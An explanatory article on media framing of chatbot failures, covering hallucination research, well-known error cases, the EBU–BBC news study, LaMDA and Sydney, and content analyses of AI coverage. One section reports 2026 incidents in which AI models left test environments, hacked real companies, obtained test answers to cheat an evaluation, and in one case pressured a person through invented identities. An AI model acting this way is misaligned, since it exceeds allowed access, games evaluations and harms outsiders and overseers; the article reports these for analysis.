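# Media Framing of Chatbot Failures and Public Beliefs About AI Capability

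## What framing, chatbot errors and beliefs about capability mean

Media framing of chatbot failures is the way news organizations select and word their reports about errors and odd behavior by chatbots, programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. The subject became prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reporters have since covered chatbots that invented court cases and one that professed love to a journalist. Critics argue that this coverage misled the public about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and whether it has a mind. They object most to the word "hallucination", the common name for false or invented material that a language model presents as true. Researchers have tested parts of the critics' argument, and several of the best studies found small effects or none.

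### Why chatbots produce false statements

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word from the words before it. Later training makes its answers more useful and accurate. To answer a question, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and a false birth date can read as smoothly as the correct one.

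In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

In the same paper the researchers proved that such errors arise even when the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restated the proof. It starts from an imagined sorting test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, with the model's own probabilities deciding which is which. The result is that

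error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both of those terms are usually small, so a model that sorts badly must also generate errors. Spelling follows patterns, which makes valid and invalid spellings easy to sort. Birthdays follow none, and each true date has 364 false rivals. In a simplified case, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear in the text again and again.

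Later training reduces these errors without removing them, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

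Writers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls them structurally inevitable and distinguishes them from human misinformation because no belief or intent to deceive lies behind them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 paper, says they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the proof concerns pretrained models, and a finished product can decline to answer.

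How often chatbots err depends heavily on the task. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, then asked follow-up questions, and required citations. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, made unsupported claims about 30 percent of the time, and about 60 percent of the time without search. The paper also cites a rate of about 1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on an older test built around well-documented topics. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five newer models invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the software packages they mentioned, and that the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. A news story about invented citations can thus reflect the error rate in one use of chatbots but not in others. Anyone who says that coverage misled the public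 has to specify the task and the year.

### Framing, wording and content

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do any or all of four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. For example, if a lawyer files a brief with court cases that a chatbot invented, a reporter might stress the lawyer's failure to check them, which suggests professional discipline as the remedy. Another reporter might suggest regulation by stressing the role of the company that released the product, and both reports can be accurate.

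Entman also located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Because readers bring their own stored ideas to a text, he warned that a frame researchers detect in it may not influence its audience. He also cited the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a single term, such as "affirmative action", can carry a whole frame. Once the term is established, a speaker who avoids it risks seeming less credible or not being understood. Critics of the term "hallucination" make the same kind of argument about how it frames chatbot errors.

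Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argued in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that this definition is too broad. Under it, almost any difference between two texts would count as a difference in framing, so ordinary persuasion by a better argument could pass for a framing effect. They urged researchers to drop the general label and separate equivalence framing, which puts the same information in other words, from emphasis framing, which changes the information. The classic example of equivalence framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Seventy-two percent of participants chose a program over a gamble when told it would save 200 people for certain, but 22 percent chose the same program when told 400 people would die.

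A wording effect is a change in belief caused by describing the same facts in different words. A content effect is a change caused by different facts or arguments. An invented news item about a town council's chatbot shows the difference.

- Plain version: "The council's chatbot gave a resident the wrong opening hours for the recycling center. She arrived on Sunday to a locked gate."
- "Hallucination" version: "The council's chatbot hallucinated the opening hours of the recycling center for a resident. She arrived on Sunday to a locked gate."
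- Audit version: the plain text, followed by "Staff checked 500 of the chatbot's answers last month and found errors in 60."

If researchers randomly assign these texts to readers and then ask how reliable chatbots are, a difference in answers between the plain and "hallucination" versions is a wording effect. A difference between the plain and audit versions is a content effect, because readers who lower their opinion after learning of 60 errors are responding to new information.

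The wording comparison is less clean than Kahneman and Tversky's, because "saves 200 of 600" and "400 of 600 die" are logically the same, whereas "hallucinated" might imply that the model made the hours up instead of copying them from an outdated page. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman describe a related idea called information leakage, in which writers tend to choose negative words when things are going badly, so readers can reasonably treat word choice as evidence. They also cite a count of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000, only 10 percent of which tested equivalent wordings. Most of what political scientists know about framing effects therefore concerns changes in content, and it offers limited support for the claim that one word misled the public.

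### Four outcomes that do not move together

Commentary on "public perception of AI" often conflates four things. Perceived capability is what people believe an AI system can do and how reliably. Trust is their willingness to rely on it. Mind attribution is the judgment that something thinks, feels, has intentions or is conscious. Support for regulation is an opinion about what governments should do.

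People can overestimate or underestimate an AI's capability, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls over-perception and under-perception. As an example of over-perception, it describes a practitioner who sees strong test results and expects the same gains on untested tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against this. One striking report might therefore affect beliefs about abilities it doesn't mention. Someone with this expectation could read about a chatbot's arithmetic error and conclude that it is also worse at translation.

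Whether people attribute minds to chatbots is a separate issue. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether people attribute consciousness to it. Surveys and experiments on news coverage can address only the second question.

The clearest evidence that these outcomes are distinct comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), an experiment with 410 US adults. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice labeled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control it. Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, giving it an average of 59 for traits of intelligence, such as memory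 and planning, and 12 for traits of experience, such as happiness and fear. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher took it slightly less often.

Colombatto and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 0.02 for a positive correlation between attributed consciousness and advice-taking, which means that the data fit no correlation about fifty times better than a positive one. Yet people who gave higher consciousness ratings also reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general, so stated trust and advice-taking can differ. The researchers measured attributions and did not change them, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a news story raised one of these ratings.

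Support for regulation is the hardest of the four to interpret. One person may want strict rules because chatbots seem too unreliable for hospitals, and another because they seem powerful enough to be dangerous, so a rise in support after a wave of coverage could reflect either belief. A lawyer who reads about cases invented by a chatbot may also stop using chatbots for legal research without changing her view of AI law or her view, if she has one, on whether machines have minds.

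### Factual-error stories and misbehavior stories

News reports of chatbot failures fall into two groups. In a factual-error story, a chatbot gets something wrong, such as a date, a legal citation, or the number of letters in a word. In a misbehavior story, an AI system seems to act on wishes or goals of its own, as when it declares love or resists an instruction.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a reason to expect stories about simple errors and stories about apparent deception to have opposite effects on perceived capability. In their laboratory experiments, people judged AI by human standards of difficulty. They treated failure at a task humans find easy, and success at a task humans find hard, as highly informative about the system's overall performance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3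 each time. Readers who learn of this error and reason as the participants did will think less of the whole system, including its abilities in areas where it does well. A story in which an AI system appears to plan and conceal can lead them to the opposite inference, because humans find sustained deception difficult.

A chatbot's declaration of love fits this scheme less well because it doesn't demonstrate a difficult skill. It is more likely to affect how much of a mind people attribute to the chatbot. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that people perceive more consciousness in a chatbot when its output has an emotional tone and includes autobiographical remarks. Ratings of experience and intelligence were far apart in the advice experiment, so such a story might not change how capable people think the chatbot is.

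One experiment also casts some doubt on the easy-task mechanism. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids by significantly more, in the statistical sense, than errors on hard ones, although they did more damage to participants' stated expectations of AI. The number of failures people see may matter more for reliance than how silly the failures look, though watching a tool fail repeatedly is a stronger experience than reading one article about it.

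If the two kinds of story do shift beliefs about AI capability in opposite directions, a study that groups them as "negative AI news" could find no average effect even if each kind had one. Readers could learn little about either kind from that result.

### From event to policy preference

Coverage of chatbot failures has shaped public opinion in the way critics describe only if an event occurred, reporters covered it in a certain way, people saw the coverage, it changed their beliefs, and those new beliefs changed what they wanted from government. No common type of study tests this whole sequence.

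| Link | Evidence that can test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event to report | Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts to count what they contain, checked against a record of the event | Says nothing about readers |
| Report to exposure | Audience figures; survey questions about news use | People misremember what they read |
| Exposure to belief | Survey experiments, which give respondents different texts at random; linkage studies, which join a content analysis to a survey through each respondent's reported news use | Experiments force people to read; linkage studies cannot fully separate the effect of news from the choice of news |
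| Belief to policy preference | Experiments that change a belief and also measure policy views; surveys that measure both | Surveys alone show only that the two go together |

Researchers sometimes assume that news coverage shapes readers' beliefs without measuring those beliefs. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analyzed 5,846 news articles from the months around ChatGPT's release. They introduce the work by saying that coverage has arguably become an important force in shaping public perception, but their data consist of articles, and they state that they do not establish formal causality even for the changes in language. Survey experiments can isolate a word's effect on a reader who has just seen it, but they don't show whether that reader would have clicked on the article or would remember it a month later.

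The last link is doubtful too. In experiments by Sahn and colleagues on school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution and access to hospitals, negative wording made respondents angrier and more worried about a problem, and more inclined to think it deserved government attention. In parallel tests, the researchers reworded the proposed remedy, and support for it did not change. They tested problems and remedies separately, however, so they did not measure whether people who became more worried about a problem also changed their policy opinions.

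## Well-known chatbot failures and how the press reported them

The first step in that chain, from event to report, is the easiest to inspect because the event and the early stories usually leave a record. Individual cases show which framings readers could have seen and whom reporters held responsible, but not what readers came to believe. Famous cases are also a poor guide to ordinary coverage, which researchers have studied quantitatively.

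### Errors of fact

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its planned rival to ChatGPT, with an animation in which the chatbot listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope for a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February under the headline "Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad", which named both the program and the company. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 8 percent that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. A second Reuters headline, "Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad", linked the fall to the mistake.

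The error and the loss are less closely connected than that headline suggests. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and Google held an event in Paris that day that disappointed investors, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the error. The mistake may have come from NASA's 2022 announcement that astronomers had "for the first time" used Webb to photograph a planet outside our solar system, which is easy to misread as a claim about the first such photograph ever. Readers would have learned more about how chatbots go wrong from that explanation than from the word "flubs".

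In the Bard case the blame fell on a company, but in *Mata v. Avianca* it fell mostly on the user. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. The New York Times made the case widely known that May with the headline "Here's What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT". The article itself gave the program a more active role, with the sentence "ChatGPT had invented everything." Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

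The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 in June. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the decisions and for standing by them after the airline and the court had questioned whether they existed. He suggested that the outcome might have been different if they had admitted the problem early. People still often retell the case as one in which a court punished lawyers for using ChatGPT.

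Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could claim the discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Many reports focused on the claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This was the tribunal's summary of the airline's position, which the tribunal called remarkable and rejected.

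The Air Canada chatbot may not have used a large language model. Moffatt used it in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about how it worked. It could have been an older program repeating a badly written script. Ars Technica's headline, "Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot", made the error look like those in *Mata*, and the case now often appears in lists of AI hallucinations, where it may not belong. How the chatbot worked makes no difference to who pays, but a reader who took the story as evidence about large language models may have learned something false.

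In May 2024, soon after Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States, users posted screenshots of summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small serving of rocks each day. The BBC's headline was "Google AI search tells users to glue pizza and eat rocks". Google first replied that the examples came from uncommon searches. A week later Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged odd and inaccurate results but said that AI Overviews generally did not "hallucinate". The system had taken the glue advice from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

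Reid also said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fakes, including one about leaving dogs in hot cars. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, and its explanation hardly excused the real errors, since failing to recognize a joke is a serious fault in a search engine. Still, that fault differed from the one in *Mata*, where ChatGPT invented cases, because AI Overviews had repeated sentences that people wrote.

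### The EBU and BBC study

Stories about single answers don't show how often chatbots get things wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC tried to measure this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They all asked the same 30 core questions, which the organizers had based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers (EBU press release, 2025), and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to the core questions.

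The journalists assessed five things:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- editorializing, which means adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain
- whether a non-expert would get enough context

Reviewers could rate each answer on five criteria as having no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". Forty-five percent of answers had a significant issue on at least one criterion, and 81 percent had at least some issues. Thirty-one percent had significant issues with sourcing, 20 percent with accuracy and 14 percent with context.

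The sourcing category included claims that the cited source did not support, attributions that were wrong or impossible to check, and answers that gave no source. An answer could therefore be true in every detail and still count toward the 45 percent. One product also accounted for much of the total.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
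| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

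Some of the errors were obvious. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, found an answer that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as reporting.

News outlets shortened these findings in different ways. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) put accuracy in the headline and said that the assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". The Sofia Globe used the same phrase in its headline, *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, while The News International used the stronger verb "distort" in *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. A Pew Research Center newsletter led with the 81 percent figure. The EBU's own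 web page for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) had already simplified the findings, saying that AI "routinely misrepresents news content".

"Misrepresent" fairly describes an answer that credits a broadcaster with something it never reported, but not a correct answer that lacks a link. The share of answers that distorted the news in the ordinary sense is probably between 20 and 45 percent, and the published categories don't allow a more precise estimate.

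The participating broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they were grading how products that compete with them for readers treated their own journalism. In the same report, the EBU and BBC asked for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work, for prominent links to the originals, and for regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content. They also cited the *Financial Times*, which had reported a fall of 25 to 30 percent in readers arriving from search engines. DW reported that the EBU's members were pressing governments to enforce existing laws, and that the EBU had joined the "Facts In: Facts Out" campaign, aimed at AI companies.

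According to DW, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. This guards against favoring one product but not against being strict with all of them, and the study had no human-written answers for comparison. The organizers did publish their criteria and many checkable examples. They also reported, though it weakened their case, that the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's tests had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since its earlier study, published in February 2025. The 45 percent is best read as the rate at which free chatbots in mid-2025 fell short of broadcasters' standards for journalism, which are stricter than a test of accuracy alone.

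The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. They had called for regular testing but acknowledged that their method relied heavily on journalists, who could need several hours to check a single answer. AI companies have released newer models since the study, so anyone who quotes its figure in the present tense is describing older products.

### LaMDA and "Sydney"

Stories about chatbot misbehavior began before ChatGPT. In June 2022 The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". The engineer, Blake Lemoine, had been testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, and had concluded that it was sentient, or able to feel. In his conversations with it, LaMDA had produced statements about its feelings and a fear of being turned off. The headline presented the claim as one man's belief, and the article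 included Google's denial and the doubts of outside scholars.

Tiku wrote in the article that when she asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said she had treated it like a robot and so got a robot's answers. But if the answer depends on how the questioner approaches the program, LaMDA's statements to Lemoine are weak evidence of an inner life. Lemoine had also published a transcript assembled from several sessions, with some of his own questions edited. He disclosed this in the transcript, but people who saw only the most striking lines online had no way to know it. Google placed him on leave and then dismissed him in July.

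The LaMDA story centered on Lemoine, but the next one centered on the chatbot. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had the internal code name Sydney. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. The newspaper published the transcript under the headline "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive'", followed by a devil emoji.

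*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) about six months after ChatGPT's release, included this headline in a set of hyperbolic ones, along with one about Bing's "unhinged" messages. In the article, Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, objected to the habit of attributing thinking and knowing to a tool. CJR gave the New York Times piece as an example, saying it claimed that the chatbot wanted to "be alive".

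That description is a little unfair, since the headline put the words in quotation marks and the chatbot had produced them. But the quotation left out that Roose had explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", a hidden part of the personality, and had invited the chatbot to describe its own. The line about being alive came in its account of what such a self might feel. Roose wrote in his column that he had pushed the system toward unusual topics and that he knew it was not sentient, so readers who went past the headline had this context on the day of publication.

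Microsoft treated the episode as a product fault. It explained that long conversations could confuse the model and soon limited users to five exchanges per session. The word "unhinged" instead suggests a disturbed person, a problem that would call for a different remedy.

Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, told CJR that such coverage amounted to "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He may be right, but the article includes no data on what the public understood. The interviewees' claims about the coverage itself were better supported. The technology reporter Paris Martineau blamed shrinking newsrooms and the need for web traffic, and suggested that style guides should forbid reporters from anthropomorphizing chatbots.

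### Models that entered real companies' systems

LaMDA and Sydney had only produced text, but in 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had taken harmful actions against outsiders. This makes it harder to argue that the coverage is sensational. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that during a test of their hacking skills, several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had gained access to the answers to the test.

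In the title of its statement, OpenAI described a partnership "to address security incident during model evaluation". The statement called the event "unprecedented" but did not use the word "rogue". Reuters used that word in the headline and first sentence of *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), attributing it to OpenAI without quotation marks. The Associated Press similarly attributed the word to OpenAI in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). That story, which ABC News carried, opened with a comparison to science fiction.

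"Rogue" suggests a system that has turned against its makers for purposes of its own. OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which is closer to breaking in to steal exam answers. But the company also described the models as if they had minds, saying they "inferred" where the answers might be and looked for a way to "cheat". Objections to anthropomorphic language in the press would therefore apply to the press release as well.

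Other outlets assigned the blame differently. Booth's headline in TIME, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), put it on the company, while Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) presented the same event as an accident. In the ABC News story, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave a reason to distrust the dramatic version. He observed that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. On this view, a story about misbehavior can serve as advertising.

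Later reporting made OpenAI look worse. In July the company had said that its own security team discovered the activity. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known of the breach until a week after it happened. The article also described an outside analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which focused on how the agents had coordinated.

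OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes Claude, to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had entered the systems of three organizations during exercises. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model's conduct. It said Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation.

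The choice of verb varied here too. The Associated Press used "hacked" in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), while Fox Business used the milder "accessed" in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Anthropic's own phrase was "gained unauthorized access", which is roughly what "hacked" means.

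In September, Anthropic withdrew its main reassurance. After a longer investigation that found a fourth incident, it judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence with a bias toward continuing, and they had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers had replayed parts of the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still went ahead, and stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

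This correction counts against the usual complaint that the press exaggerates. A reporter who faithfully relayed Anthropic's first statement would have told readers that the models had made an understandable mistake, but the more alarming coverage turned out to be closer to the truth about their conduct. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done, so the idea of a machine with its own agenda was as unsupported in September as it had been in July.

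By August, the press was using "rogue" as a category for AI incidents. In the Associated Press story *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Ortutay (2026) wrote that the news added to "worries about bots going rogue" and that the model had accessed the internet "on its own". She also quoted a statement in which Meta said that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had inadvertently given the model access. ABC7 San Francisco gave its report a restrained headline, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), but invited readers in the summary to "add Meta to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue".

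In another case covered by the same Associated Press story, the strong language came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government agency that tests AI models. The institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" by agents it was testing. One agent had invented online identities to pressure a person. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the activity. It also disclosed that it had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

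In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model had stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider the behavior misalignment. Anthropic had made a similar claim in July and retracted it, which is a reason to treat Google's claim as provisional.

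The word "escaped" in Moon's (2026) headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, fits OpenAI's models better than Gemini, because Irregular, the testing partner, had accidentally left internet access open. The summary beneath the headline blamed the partner's misconfiguration. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, added directly below the headline that the details pointed to human error.

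Axios gave its article about the event three different titles. The headline on the page was "Google's AI hacked three companies in testing", the title on shared links was *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), and the browser tab read "Google Gemini accessed three companies during AI hacking test". The headline presents the AI as the culprit, the shared-link title presents the event as the company's blunder, and the browser title could describe a test that went as planned. Researchers who recorded only one title would reach different conclusions about whom Axios held responsible, depending on which they chose.

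## What content analyses found in news coverage of chatbots

Researchers studying ordinary coverage have coded thousands of articles and headlines, most from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Their results appear to conflict. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) classified 28 percent of 24,827 articles as positive and only about 6 percent as negative. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) found that "impending danger" was the most common theme in 671 British headlines. Much of the conflict comes from which texts the researchers collected and how they coded them.

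### Three ways to code a headline

Most of the figures come from sentiment scoring, frame semantics or hand coding. These methods can differ widely on a single headline, such as "The owner of Insider and Politico tells journalists: AI is coming for your jobs," from the collection that Karanouh (2023) analyzed in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*.

Sentiment scoring estimates whether a text's language is positive, negative or neutral. Karanouh used VADER, a program designed for social media posts. It looks up a text's words in a list that people have rated for emotional tone and adds up the ratings, with adjustments for features such as negation. VADER labeled the headline about journalists' jobs neutral. Xian and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a language model, that other researchers had trained on tweets. It can take context into account,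 but it correctly labeled only about 74 percent of tweets in a standard test, and news articles are longer and usually more restrained than tweets.

In frame semantics, a "frame" is a type of situation with a fixed set of roles, which differs from Entman's use of the word. Ryazanov and colleagues give the example "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, in which "artists" fill the role of Speaker and "against using AI-generated images" is the Topic. The researchers used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI in this way, then compared how common each frame was before and after ChatGPT's release. The software would label the headline about journalists' jobs as an owner telling journalists something, but probably not as being about danger, because "coming for your jobs" contains none of the usual words for risk, harm or warning.

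In hand coding, people read each text and assign it to a category. Karanouh labeled the jobs headline negative. Roe and Perkins would probably have coded it as impending danger, the category they gave a similar *Daily Mail* headline about AI and a quarter of jobs. The same sentence can be coded as neutral, as reported speech, or as a threat.

People are better than these programs at identifying implications, but they don't always agree with each other. Ryazanov and colleagues had two annotators, one trained in computer science and one in social science, independently code samples of sentences. They agreed on about 80 percent of the sentences about danger. For sentences that might describe AI in human terms, they agreed on only 65 percent of those from before ChatGPT's release and 60 percent of those from after it. The computer scientist counted 12 descriptions of AI as emotional in the 190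 sentences from before the release and 21 in the 200 from after it, while the social scientist counted 7 and 2.

### Why some studies found optimism and others alarm

Two further studies relied on closer reading. In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) examined the stories the international press told about ChatGPT. Kung's (2026) master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, examined four Taiwanese news outlets.

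| Study | Texts | Period | Method | Result on tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets | January 2018 to November 2023 | Sentiment scoring | 28% positive, 66% neutral, about 6% negative |
| Karanouh | 7,989 headlines, left after cleaning a set of 10,902 | November 2022 to March 2023 | Sentiment scoring | 43% positive, 38% neutral, 19% negative |
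| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Frame semantics and some hand coding | Articles with danger-related language rose from 38% to 45% |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines | January to May 2023 | Hand coding | 37% impending danger, 13% positive capabilities |
| Yadlin and Marciano | 294 items from three peak days | February and May 2023 | Narrative analysis | Only negative predictions about political uses |
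| Kung | 988 articles from four Taiwanese outlets | After ChatGPT's release | Content analysis of risks and benefits | Optimism linked to national industry |

The positive results are partly due to the tools. Karanouh checked VADER's labels by recoding the headlines that contained the word "job", and the number of negative labels nearly doubled. VADER had labeled "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" positive, probably because its word list rates "intelligence" as positive, which raises the score of any headline containing "artificial intelligence". That phrase appeared about 640 times in the collection. VADER also labeled positive a headline that described ChatGPT's predictions as "not good news" for reporters. The program normally reverses the rating of "good" after "not", so Karanouh may have removed the "not" when cleaning the text.

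The choice of texts also matters. The collection Xian and colleagues used includes 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, which distribute press releases. These items make up 12 percent of the collection, and companies rarely issue press releases about their chatbots' mistakes. The researchers suggest that these releases might explain why local and specialized US outlets scored as more positive than national ones. Karanouh's headlines may have a similar problem. "Post" and "council" each appear about 200 times, probably because *Forbes* puts "Council Post" before the titles of articles by paying members of its business councils.

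Average tone also depends on the mix of subjects covered. In Xian and colleagues' sample, articles about business and new products had a more positive tone than those about regulation and security, which were often neutral to negative. Corporate technology accounted for 38 percent of the Indian articles, while regulation and security accounted for 35 percent of the Canadian ones. Kung's findings fit this pattern. Taiwan makes many of the chips that AI needs, and its news outlets often presented generative AI as a matter of national competitiveness.

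Ryazanov and colleagues found a turn toward caution because they measured change. The Warning frame became three times as common after ChatGPT's release. Annotators also coded 400 sentences that contained a danger-related frame, and the share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. These shares apply only to sentences selected for danger-related language, not to coverage as a whole. Danger-related frames made up 1.8 percent of all frames before the release and 2.2 percent after it. Danger could therefore become more prominent while most articles remained neutral or positive in tone, as Xian and colleagues found.

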